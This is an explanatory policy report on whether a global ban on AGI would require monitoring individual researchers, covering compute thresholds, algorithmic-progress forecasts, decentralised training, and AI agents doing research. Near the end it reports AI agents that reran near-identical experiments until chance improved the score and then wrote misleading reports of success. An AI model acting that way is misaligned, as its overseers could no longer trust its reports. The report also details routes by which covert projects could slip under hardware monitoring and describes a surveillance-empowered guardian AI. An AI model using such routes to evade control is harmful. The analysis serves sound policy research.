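# Monitoring individual researchers and small teams to prevent covert AGI

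## Why a ban on rival AGI raises the question of watching individuals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at it. Some researchers believe that a superintelligence built before anyone knows how to control it would probably wipe out humanity, and they want to ban its development everywhere until someone does know. A ban that covered the large AI companies but missed another developer would not achieve this. Their proposals therefore include a blocking mandate, a standing instruction to prevent anyone else from building AGI or superintelligence. The enforcer might be a coalition of states or a guardian AI, meaning a superhuman AI with limited tasks. Either way, someone has to decide whether the mandate covers only governments and companies or also a lone researcher with a few computers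 at home.

Whether a ban requires watching individuals depends largely on what it takes to build advanced AI. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names compute, algorithms and data as the main drivers of progress. Compute is computing power. A developer trains a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well on the training data. FLOP is the number of those operations, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip performs about 990 trillion a second at 16-bit precision, and hardware with the same performance is one H100-equivalent. Algorithms are the methods, such as the design of the model and the training procedure. Data is the text, images and other material the model learns from.

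These inputs partly substitute for one another. A better algorithm reaches the same capability with fewer operations, so restricting only chips does not stop progress through algorithms and data. Scher notes that chips and data centres are also the only input with much of a physical footprint. Inspectors can count chips, whereas a better training method can be kept in a file or in someone's head.

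### A guardian AI with the world under surveillance

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on building AGI himself, proposed giving a machine the job of blocking rival AGI in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He was worried about the Singularity, the point at which superhuman AI drives technological change beyond human control. His academic version of the proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), describes a system with "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers" that would either prevent the Singularity permanently or delay it until humanity understood how to bring it about well.

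The 2011 article describes the AI Nanny in more detail. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. It would be connected to powerful online and physical surveillance systems all over the world, and it would control a huge number of robots, with links to robot factories, building automation and self-driving cars. It would choose the actions it calculated would best serve an explicit set of preprogrammed goals. Some of these goals would serve humanity, such as helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Others would strongly inhibit the AI from changing its own goals, rapidly altering its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to stay open to suggestions that it had misread its goals, and it would have to hand the world over to a more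 intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary.

Another goal, the blocking mandate, is to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten the Nanny's ability to carry out its other goals. A rival AGI is the clearest example, and much of the design depends on there not being one. Critics raised with Goertzel the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any AI will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this holds for an AI competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have no equals unless someone managed "to sneak past its defenses" and build one. A single successful rival would therefore breach the ban and also remove one of his reasons for expecting the Nanny to stay harmless.

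Goertzel wanted worldwide surveillance because he thought advancing technology lets individuals and groups do more damage with less intelligence and money, while human institutions fall further behind in keeping watch. He asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining forces with terrorists. He also thought halting technology was impractical and halting it permanently was undesirable, which is why the Nanny's term is limited.

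Goertzel's case also depends on the Nanny being much easier to build than an AI that could safely bring about a good Singularity. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* summarises an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that building a safe Nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI. Goertzel now has a different emphasis, and Shapira introduces him in *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira* as an optimist who thinks AGI is more likely to do good if people develop it in an open, decentralised way.

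### A treaty that starts with chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that has long warned about superintelligence, would leave enforcement to governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt development until superintelligence can be built safely, potentially for decades. The halt is mainly aimed at superintelligence, but it is meant to take effect before anyone creates an AGI able to automate AI research, because such a system could very quickly shorten the remaining distance to superintelligence.

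The draft limits the total number of operations (FLOP) in a training run. Anyone may train with up to 10²² FLOP without oversight. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training. That ceiling was already slightly below the state of the art in August 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A stricter ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Developers have released the weights of many such models, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now stop people from using them, but think it feasible to stop people from substantially modifying them.

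The draft's rules on chips make these limits enforceable. Any group of connected or co-located chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity must be kept in a declared facility that is open to inspection. The parties have 120 days to find and register all such groups. Smaller groups may stay where they are, unmonitored, as long as nobody combines them or uses them for prohibited training. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

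The chip limit and the training limits are linked by training time, which is the number of operations divided by the chips' speed. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, need 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. The other times in the table follow by proportion.

| Training operations | What the draft agreement does above this level | Time on 16 H100s | Time on eight H100s |
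|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 15 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Bans further training of older models | 73 days | 5 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans all new training | 2 years | 4 years |

An owner of 16 unmonitored chips would find it impractical to train a prohibited model from scratch, but could exceed the limit on modifying an older one in under eleven weeks. That would be illegal, but it might not be noticed, because the draft's routine checks on chip use cover only declared facilities.

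The threshold of 16 is a compromise with what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues expect a data centre with 100,000 chips to be easy to locate and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, suggests a lower limit, making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Nine would cost at least $270,000. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know that nine are dangerous, but they prefer to risk hampering a few people's interesting projects with a limit that is too low, because they argue that one set too high would kill everyone. Their own draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, nevertheless uses 16, with a note that this is twice the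 book's clearly safe limit and likely still safe for some time.

Any limit on computing hardware will work only for some time, because it assumes today's algorithms. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that the need for enormous computing power "won't last forever". Even under a ban, people could study existing language models, learn something about how intelligence works, and devise algorithms efficient enough to escape monitoring. An enforcer can respond by tightening the limit, and the policy essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes letting an international agency do so as algorithms improve. Each reduction would bring owners of smaller machines under the limit.

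MIRI proposes restricting the research as well. Its draft covers work that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or cut the compute it needs, training methods that spread the work across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. The book's version, in *Article VIII*, also names training methods optimised for consumer hardware. The restrictions are partly meant to avoid the need to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues write would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving. They doubt that anyone could do such monitoring, and consider it morally undesirable even if it worked.

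Critics often conflate tracking chips with watching people. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander defends another US–China chip-tracking plan against readers who called it a "global panopticon". As long as a dangerous project needs thousands of specialised chips, an enforcer can do most of its work in data centres and chip factories, so the charge looks exaggerated. It looks much less exaggerated if the same project can run on hardware small enough to fit on a desk.

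### Who might break the ban

Scher distinguishes three kinds of violator. A state might run a covert superintelligence project like the Manhattan Project, with secret data centres and professional security. An established organisation such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might continue forbidden work; it would be highly skilled, but known to the authorities and generally law-abiding. A rogue academic or poorly resourced researcher might also break the ban, perhaps for ideological reasons.

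The three kinds of developer call for different kinds of enforcement. With a known company, inspectors can place auditors in the building and review the code. The main difficulty with a secret state project is finding it, but it needs staff, money and a site, and intelligence agencies have decades of experience looking for weapons programmes with those features. A lone researcher or small group may have no real site. Scher rates such people as the weakest of the three, likely to progress slowly and through the work of many people, or by discovering a new approach to AI, "if at all". This report focuses on them because a mandate to block rival AGI can be enforced against them only by watching private individuals.

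### The argument in five premises

The case for monitoring individuals runs as follows.

1. The blocking mandate tolerates no rival.
2. The hardware needed to build a rival keeps falling.
3. At some point it is hardware that individuals own.
4. Someone will try.
5. Nobody can safely stop an attempt once it has succeeded.

Therefore the enforcer must monitor individuals beforehand.

A ban that tolerates no rival AGI succeeds only if it never fails. Most prohibitions can succeed despite some violations. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still got the bomb. Scher and colleagues cite that record to explain why their own commitment is stricter. They write that a breakout to superintelligence by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They also aim to prevent accidents, since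 nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

The claim that hardware needs will keep falling is a forecast based on past trends. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single discovery can bring a larger drop, as the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, did when it reduced the number by a factor of 7.2. The argument requires only that the decline continue for long enough, and the speed of the decline determines how soon the rest of the argument applies.

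"Hardware that individuals own" can mean eight or sixteen data-centre chips, which a rich enthusiast could buy, or a gaming computer. If it means data-centre chips, the premise concerns a small number of buyers, many of whom appear in sales records, but if it means gaming computers, the premise concerns a large part of the world's population.

The premise that someone will try to build a rival AGI despite a ban covers many people over long periods, so it can hold even if nearly everyone obeys the law. Scher informally estimates that criminalisation would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the estimate speculative. Even at 1%, some people would still be working on it. The premise also assumes that at least one of them is competent enough to pose a threat.

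The last premise is that enforcement may come too late if it waits until someone has built AGI. Ordinary crimes can be dealt with afterwards because police and courts are still there. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and if someone builds that, there may be no police or courts left to respond. A weaker AGI might be stoppable for a while, but it could automate AI research and produce something far stronger within months or a few years, and anyone holding its weights could copy them.

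The conclusion that the enforcer must watch people who have done nothing wrong yet depends on a further assumption, that no gentler measure would suffice, such as fear of prison or controls built into the chips. The premises also don't settle how many people the enforcer must watch. Targeted monitoring covers listed people or organisations, chosen for their skills or resources. Universal monitoring covers everyone, or every general-purpose computer, without prior suspicion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers universal monitoring in discussing his vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future technology may make civilisation's devastation almost certain unless government becomes far better at preventing it.

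MIRI's research ban is meant to make the second premise false, so that the third never comes true. It has a drawback of the same kind, though for far fewer people. To check that nobody is doing forbidden research, governments would have to keep track of the people able to do it, through means such as interviews and employment records. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. The monitoring would begin with the agreement, while dangerous AI still needed a data centre.

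## How fast the hardware needed for a capable system shrinks

How long dangerous AI will go on needing a data centre depends on three quantities. C0 is the number of operations that would be enough today to train a dangerous system. Cs is the number that a small actor can perform in a reasonable time. The third, a, is the factor by which better methods cut the requirement each year. After t years the requirement has fallen to C0/aᵗ, and it meets the small actor's budget after T years, where

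T = ln(C0/Cs) / ln(a)

At a = 3, for example, someone who falls short by a factor of 9 has to wait two years, and someone short by a factor of 81 has to wait four.

Nobody knows C0, so any figure for it is an assumption. The figure used here is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what xAI used to train Grok 4. That estimate comes from *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* by the research group Epoch AI, which described a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP as a hundred times larger than Grok 4, the largest training run at the time. Grok 4 was not an AGI, so using this figure assumes that developers could now build something dangerous with the same number of operations.

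A small actor could use 16 H100s, the largest group that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored, at a cost of about half a million dollars. Running for a year at 40% of their theoretical speed, these chips supply about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is too little by a factor of 2,500. If progress continues to shrink the gap threefold each year, it closes in about 7 years. One high-end consumer graphics card supplies about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP a year, which is too little by a factor of 200,000, and at the same rate its gap closes in about 11 years. Whether "hardware that individuals own" means the data-centre chips or the consumer card therefore changes the estimate by only about four years.

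A longer run hardly helps the small actor. At a = 3, computing for ten years instead of one on the same chips would let them start about two years sooner, but they would finish about seven years later. The run that finishes earliest lasts about eleven months.

Cheaper hardware shortens these times. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that training performance per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. For someone with a fixed budget, the divisor then becomes ln(3 × 1.3), and the 7 and 11 years fall to about 6 and 9. Limited memory has the opposite effect. A high-end consumer card has around 32 gigabytes, far too little for the largest current models, so the figure for a single card assumes that dangerous models will get smaller as well as need less compute to train.

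### The unknown starting point

At a = 3, each tenfold change in C0 moves the closing date by 2.1 years. At a = 9, which is also a credible estimate, all closing times are half as long.

| C0 (assumed) | 16 H100s, a = 3 | One graphics card, a = 3 | 16 H100s, a = 9 | One graphics card, a = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 years | 6.9 years | 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.1 years | 11.1 years | 3.6 years | 5.6 years |
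| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 11.3 years | 15.3 years | 5.7 years | 7.7 years |
| 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 15.5 years | 19.5 years | 7.8 years | 9.7 years |

Someone who thinks 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is too low by a factor of ten thousand should therefore expect the gap for 16 H100s to close in about 15 years instead of 7. The case for monitoring individuals doesn't depend on a good estimate of C0, but it does require that C0 exist, meaning that today's methods would produce a dangerous system at some affordable scale. If they would not, a new idea is needed, and the formula does not apply until somebody has it.

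Small actors could be the first to build a capable system only if a ban had already stopped everyone larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. With methods also improving threefold a year, a company that started at Grok 4's scale and needed a hundred times more compute could make up the difference in under two years. The owner of 16 H100s would need more than eleven years to reach the same level.

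### How fast methods improve

Researchers cannot directly observe *a*, the contribution of better methods. They estimate it by measuring how much more capable models have become and subtracting the gain explained by growth in compute, so any error in either figure carries over into the estimate of *a*.

The usual figure of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which fitted statistical models to data on hundreds of language models going back to 2012. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 from the same line of work. At those rates, 16 H100s would close the gap in 4 to 11 years.

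Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' estimated capabilities with their training compute and release dates. Based on the models that got the most out of their compute, it estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 9-fold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. At 60-fold a year, the owner of 16 H100s would wait less than two years.

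A different measure, also widely quoted, is how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years, possibly because companies can charge a premium at first. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold a year, on one mathematics competition, to 1,000-fold.

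These are prices for using a model, and a model that is cheap to run may have been very expensive to train, for instance because its developer first built a larger model to teach it. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower margins. It would therefore be a mistake to put 13 into the formula, which would shorten the 7 years to 3. The price trend matters for a different danger, that running a dangerous model may soon cost very little once someone has copied it.

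### Whether small developers get the same gains

In the formula, *a* is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption and found that much of the past decade's progress does not fit it. They took a small language model, swapped out one modern component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model encodes word order, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together reduced it 7.9-fold compared with an older design, although multiplying the separate savings predicts 21.7-fold. Even with an allowance for innovations they could not test, they estimate a total of less than 100-fold for small models, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

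Most of the difference comes from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One is the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. At 2017 levels of compute, the advantage was about 77-fold. The other change is the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule of increasing a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute. They conclude that better methods have helped developers with large amounts of compute more than those with small amounts.

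Ho and colleagues looked for effects of this kind in the historical data and found them negligible. The newer evidence comes from experiments, and its direction is probably right. But the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than today's, and the results for large compute budgets are extrapolations.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and works out an extreme case. In the usual model, capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. In the extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, so better methods help only developers with enough compute to exploit them. In suitable units, a developer with T = 10 gains from better methods until A reaches 10, after which its capability stays at 100, while a developer with T = 1,000 keeps gaining until A reaches 1,000. If AI worked like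 this, and a dangerous system required more capability than a small actor's compute allowed, better methods alone would never enable that actor to build one.

Small actors are probably not so firmly stuck. Sixteen H100s are small beside a data centre, but in a year they supply twenty million times the 10¹⁶ FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves begin, so their owner would collect much of the gain that comes with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that developers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Under a ban, people with small machines would look for methods that suit small machines. Barnett (2025) considers such a shift plausible and finds that limits on compute would not by themselves slow algorithmic research dramatically.

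The value of *a* for a small developer has probably been lower than the headline estimates, but those estimates come from a period when the leading companies had little reason to reduce the hardware such a developer would need.

### What a ban on research would buy

T is inversely proportional to the logarithm of a, so slower research lengthens it. If that logarithm falls to a tenth of its value, methods improve by about 12% a year instead of threefold, and the time until 16 H100s are enough for a capable system rises from 7 years to about 70. For a single graphics card, it rises from 11 years to about 110. The best argument for restricting research now is that it delays the point at which ordinary computers are enough, and until then an enforcer has much less reason to watch the people who own them.

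The gap closes much sooner if the restrictions start late. One year of unrestricted research closes as much of it as ten years of restricted research, so each year of delay brings the closing date nine years nearer. If the restrictions began five years from now, the gap for 16 H100s would close in about 26 years instead of 71. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument without the arithmetic in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to their book. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, which seems right because a method can't be made secret again once it is published.

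Whether a ban could slow research to a tenth of its pace is much less certain. Scher informally guesses that criminalisation would leave 1% to 10% of the effort, but this supports such a slowdown only if progress falls in proportion to effort. It might fall less, because the first hundred people working on a problem usually discover more per person than the next thousand. However, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that part of the apparently steady progress in methods came from compute budgets growing about fourfold a year. A cap on training runs would remove that part even if research continued.

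Hardware would also have to stop improving. If performance per dollar kept rising 1.3-fold a year, the 70 years would shrink to about 21, and the 110 years for a graphics card to about 33. This is a strong reason for a research ban to cover chip design, as MIRI's draft does.

The 70-year estimate also assumes that people do the research. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective once AI systems can automate their work. Running such a system takes much less hardware than training it, so anyone with a copy could restart the progress the ban had stopped.

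### Starting from a downloaded model

Almost no small actor would train a model from scratch, as assumed so far, because anyone can download a released model and train it further. C0 is then only the extra compute needed to turn the best available model into a dangerous one. If that were 1% of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 16 H100s would be enough in about 3 years, and if it were 0.04%, they would be enough today. Nobody has a good estimate of this quantity either, and it can drop as soon as a company releases a better model.

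According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less on several measures, including exams in science and general knowledge and a ranking based on users' votes. These measures are weak guides to performance on long, open-ended work such as AI research, where the lag may well be greater.

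Small actors also benefit because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Reasoning models can also solve harder problems when they run for longer, so people might get dangerous capabilities from a released model without further training. If that takes a lot of computing, though, it may be possible only in large clusters that an enforcer already monitors.

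The size of small actors' advantage depends on whether companies keep releasing open models. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, puts the cost of training the most recent open models at over $100 million and doubts that companies would give away models that cost $10 billion. If releases stopped, small actors would have to start from the last model released. A ban imposed after the release of a dangerous model would be much harder to enforce, because it would have to control the hardware that runs AI as well as the hardware that trains it.

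### Pooling other people's machines

Some groups fall between the lone owner of 16 chips and the large company because they use borrowed or donated hardware. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the hardware to a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lori Huang. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the plan was for 11 racks of 72 Nvidia chips each to run for about three months and perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about half a percent of Grok 4's training compute, and 16 H100s would need more than 13 years to do it. Marin publishes its code and logs during training, whereas a covert project could hardly ask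 for such a gift.

A small team could try to combine scattered machines over the internet. The main obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training every chip shares its updates with the others after each step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years over typical home connections. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before sending a compressed version of its updates.

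*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind to date. Participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Each trained their own copy of the model for 30 steps at a time, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each, and carried the remainder over to the next round. This cut the traffic more than 146-fold. Anyone could join, and a program checked whether each contribution improved the model. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, just above the 65.6% of Llama-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre in 2023.

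Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B needed roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.1% of Grok 4's compute. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, counts about 20 participants, each using eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips rather than a home computer. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each participant's machine would exceed the limit in MIRI's draft. The next project on the same network, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* (2026), produced a much smaller model, with 10 billion parameters.

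The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but does not expect this to happen this decade because someone would have to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network worth as much as Bitcoin's mining equipment, around $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷. Splitting a run across eight sites instead of one reduces performance as much as cutting the compute by a third, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a single data centre to perform as well.

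These precedents are public movements, and a secret group cannot advertise for volunteers. But it might manage with a modest number of trusted members. A hundred people with 16 H100s each would be within MIRI's hardware limit, and their chips together could perform up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations a year, twenty times the draft's ceiling for a training run.

Phones and laptops are a much poorer source of computing power. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. It made the estimate for Plan A, its proposed US–China deal on AI. Astral Codex Ten reports the estimate and concludes that even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist so many devices. In theory, 200,000 high-end graphics cards could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, but most devices are far weaker than these cards, and small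 memories and slow connections waste much of their computing power.

At current growth rates, the world's consumer hardware will not double until the mid-2030s, so more and faster devices do not threaten Plan A's estimate soon, but better algorithms might. The estimate is for training with today's methods. If the hardware requirement fell threefold a year, the share of all devices needed would drop from 5–10% to 0.02–0.04% in five years. That is still a few million machines, but it would no longer be obvious that nobody could gather them quietly.

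### The brain as proof of what is possible

All these projections extrapolate from today's language models, but the human brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts, while a single H100 can draw 700. Estimates of how much computation the brain does differ by orders of magnitude, but a common one is 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same as one H100. Twenty years of learning at that rate takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. If C0 were that low, the gap would close in about one year for 16 H100s and about five years for a graphics card. The comparison is crude, but it shows that the laws of physics do not keep general intelligence out of reach of hardware that individuals can buy.

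The counterargument is that the brain shows general intelligence is possible but not how to build it. Researchers have studied the brain and tried brain-like designs for decades, and none has delivered general intelligence. Sudden advances that work with far less compute than frontier systems use have been rare. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, even the transformer reduced the compute needed by only about 8-fold at the lower accuracy level, and the rest of its advantage appeared only at larger scale. Twenty years of learning is also only part of what it takes to produce an adult brain. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the design that a newborn starts with, and a developer would have to find a substitute through research.

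The reply is a good reason to think a brain-like shortcut unlikely in any given year, but a weaker reason to rule one out over the decades a ban might have to last, since neuroscience will advance and AI may help with the search. Barnett calls a dramatically more efficient approach speculative, but warns that it could make limits on training compute obsolete. Such a discovery would cut the hardware requirement in one jump, without warning to an enforcer who had planned to lower the hardware limit year by year.

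## What a small team can do and what gives it away

Finding a method that cut the hardware requirement in one jump would take experiments, which need hardware too. An enforcer who watches data centres has some chance of anticipating the discovery if the experiments need a data centre, but would have to find the researchers if three people could run them in a spare room.

### How much hardware past discoveries took

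The best evidence comes from the 2025 paper by Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, which lists 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time. All 36 concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including those in side experiments, and noted the combined speed of the chips. The transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine, whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. A high-end graphics card could repeat all of the transformer experiments in about six days.

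Half of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ operations each, which eight H100s can perform in under four days. Nine of them took almost none. Most of the nine are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware for a short time because they split work across many chips, and one needed the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

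About half of the innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and about two-thirds needed no more than 16, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. A MIRI post on covert projects concludes that the draft's chip controls alone would stop only about a third of such research.

Some of the innovations also needed few people. Nine of the 36 come from papers with three authors or fewer, and Noam Shazeer of Google published one, the SwiGLU component, alone. These researchers could consult colleagues and build on earlier work, but most of that work is public, so a covert team could build on it too.

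The figure of one half probably overstates what a small team could do today. Barnett's appendix gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, all from 2023 or earlier. For the eight innovations from 2024, it gives only the number of operations. Seven of the eight took between 6.6 × 10²² and 3.9 × 10²³ operations, and sixteen H100s would need between four months and two years for each. Among innovations that took a measurable number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold. Both grew faster than the performance a dollar buys, so cheaper chips do not explain the whole increase. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress.

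The published totals also omit failed experiments, which Barnett could not count because papers mostly report the ones that worked. The first paper on a method often leaves it to others to show that the method works in large models, and Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas do well in small experiments and badly in large ones. Someone with 16 chips might find a promising method and be unable to tell whether it would work in a large model. To find out, they would need a bigger cluster, where, under MIRI's draft, inspectors would be checking the code for unapproved methods.

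The researchers in Barnett's sample had plenty of chips and little reason to economise, so they may have used much more compute than they needed. Barnett expects people short of compute to run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

### AI agents as research staff

Barnett did not cover post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a raw model to follow instructions and solve problems. Post-training has usually taken much less compute than pretraining, and a small team working from a downloaded model would naturally start there. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, can already do much of a research team's work at this stage.

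Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, gave four copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.5 eight AI chips each and a raw model with four billion parameters. The agents chose the training data, wrote the code, ran the experiments and decided what to try next, without research advice from humans. In 104 hours they raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3. The post-trained version from the raw model's developer scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know about, their model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9. The work cost about $12,000, including the chips and the agents. Sixteen of the same chips could have done it in about nine days.

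The agents reached this level by combining known methods. All four settled on the same dataset within the first hour and tried few alternatives. They caught formatting and length errors in the data but rarely checked whether its answers were correct. Matching an existing small model is also a much easier goal than advancing the frontier.

Agents have done worse when asked for something new. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would match one from a recent paper by human researchers. Neither model had seen the paper. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time, nearly as much as the four Athanor agents used in total. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Sol's, which apparently copied older methods, achieved 15% of the human paper's gain after adjusting for the extra time it took. Both agents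 repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote misleading reports of success. Newer models, which had probably been trained on the paper, still could not fully match its technique.

A much larger trial had a similar outcome. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, mostly using open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The agents reliably checked results when they ran the code but produced few new ideas.

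Agents already do a lot of research work at the leading companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Two months later, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

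The independent evaluator METR has tried to measure the effect of AI assistance on the pace of progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with 80% of the current speed-up tentatively attributed to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on the method of analysis. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

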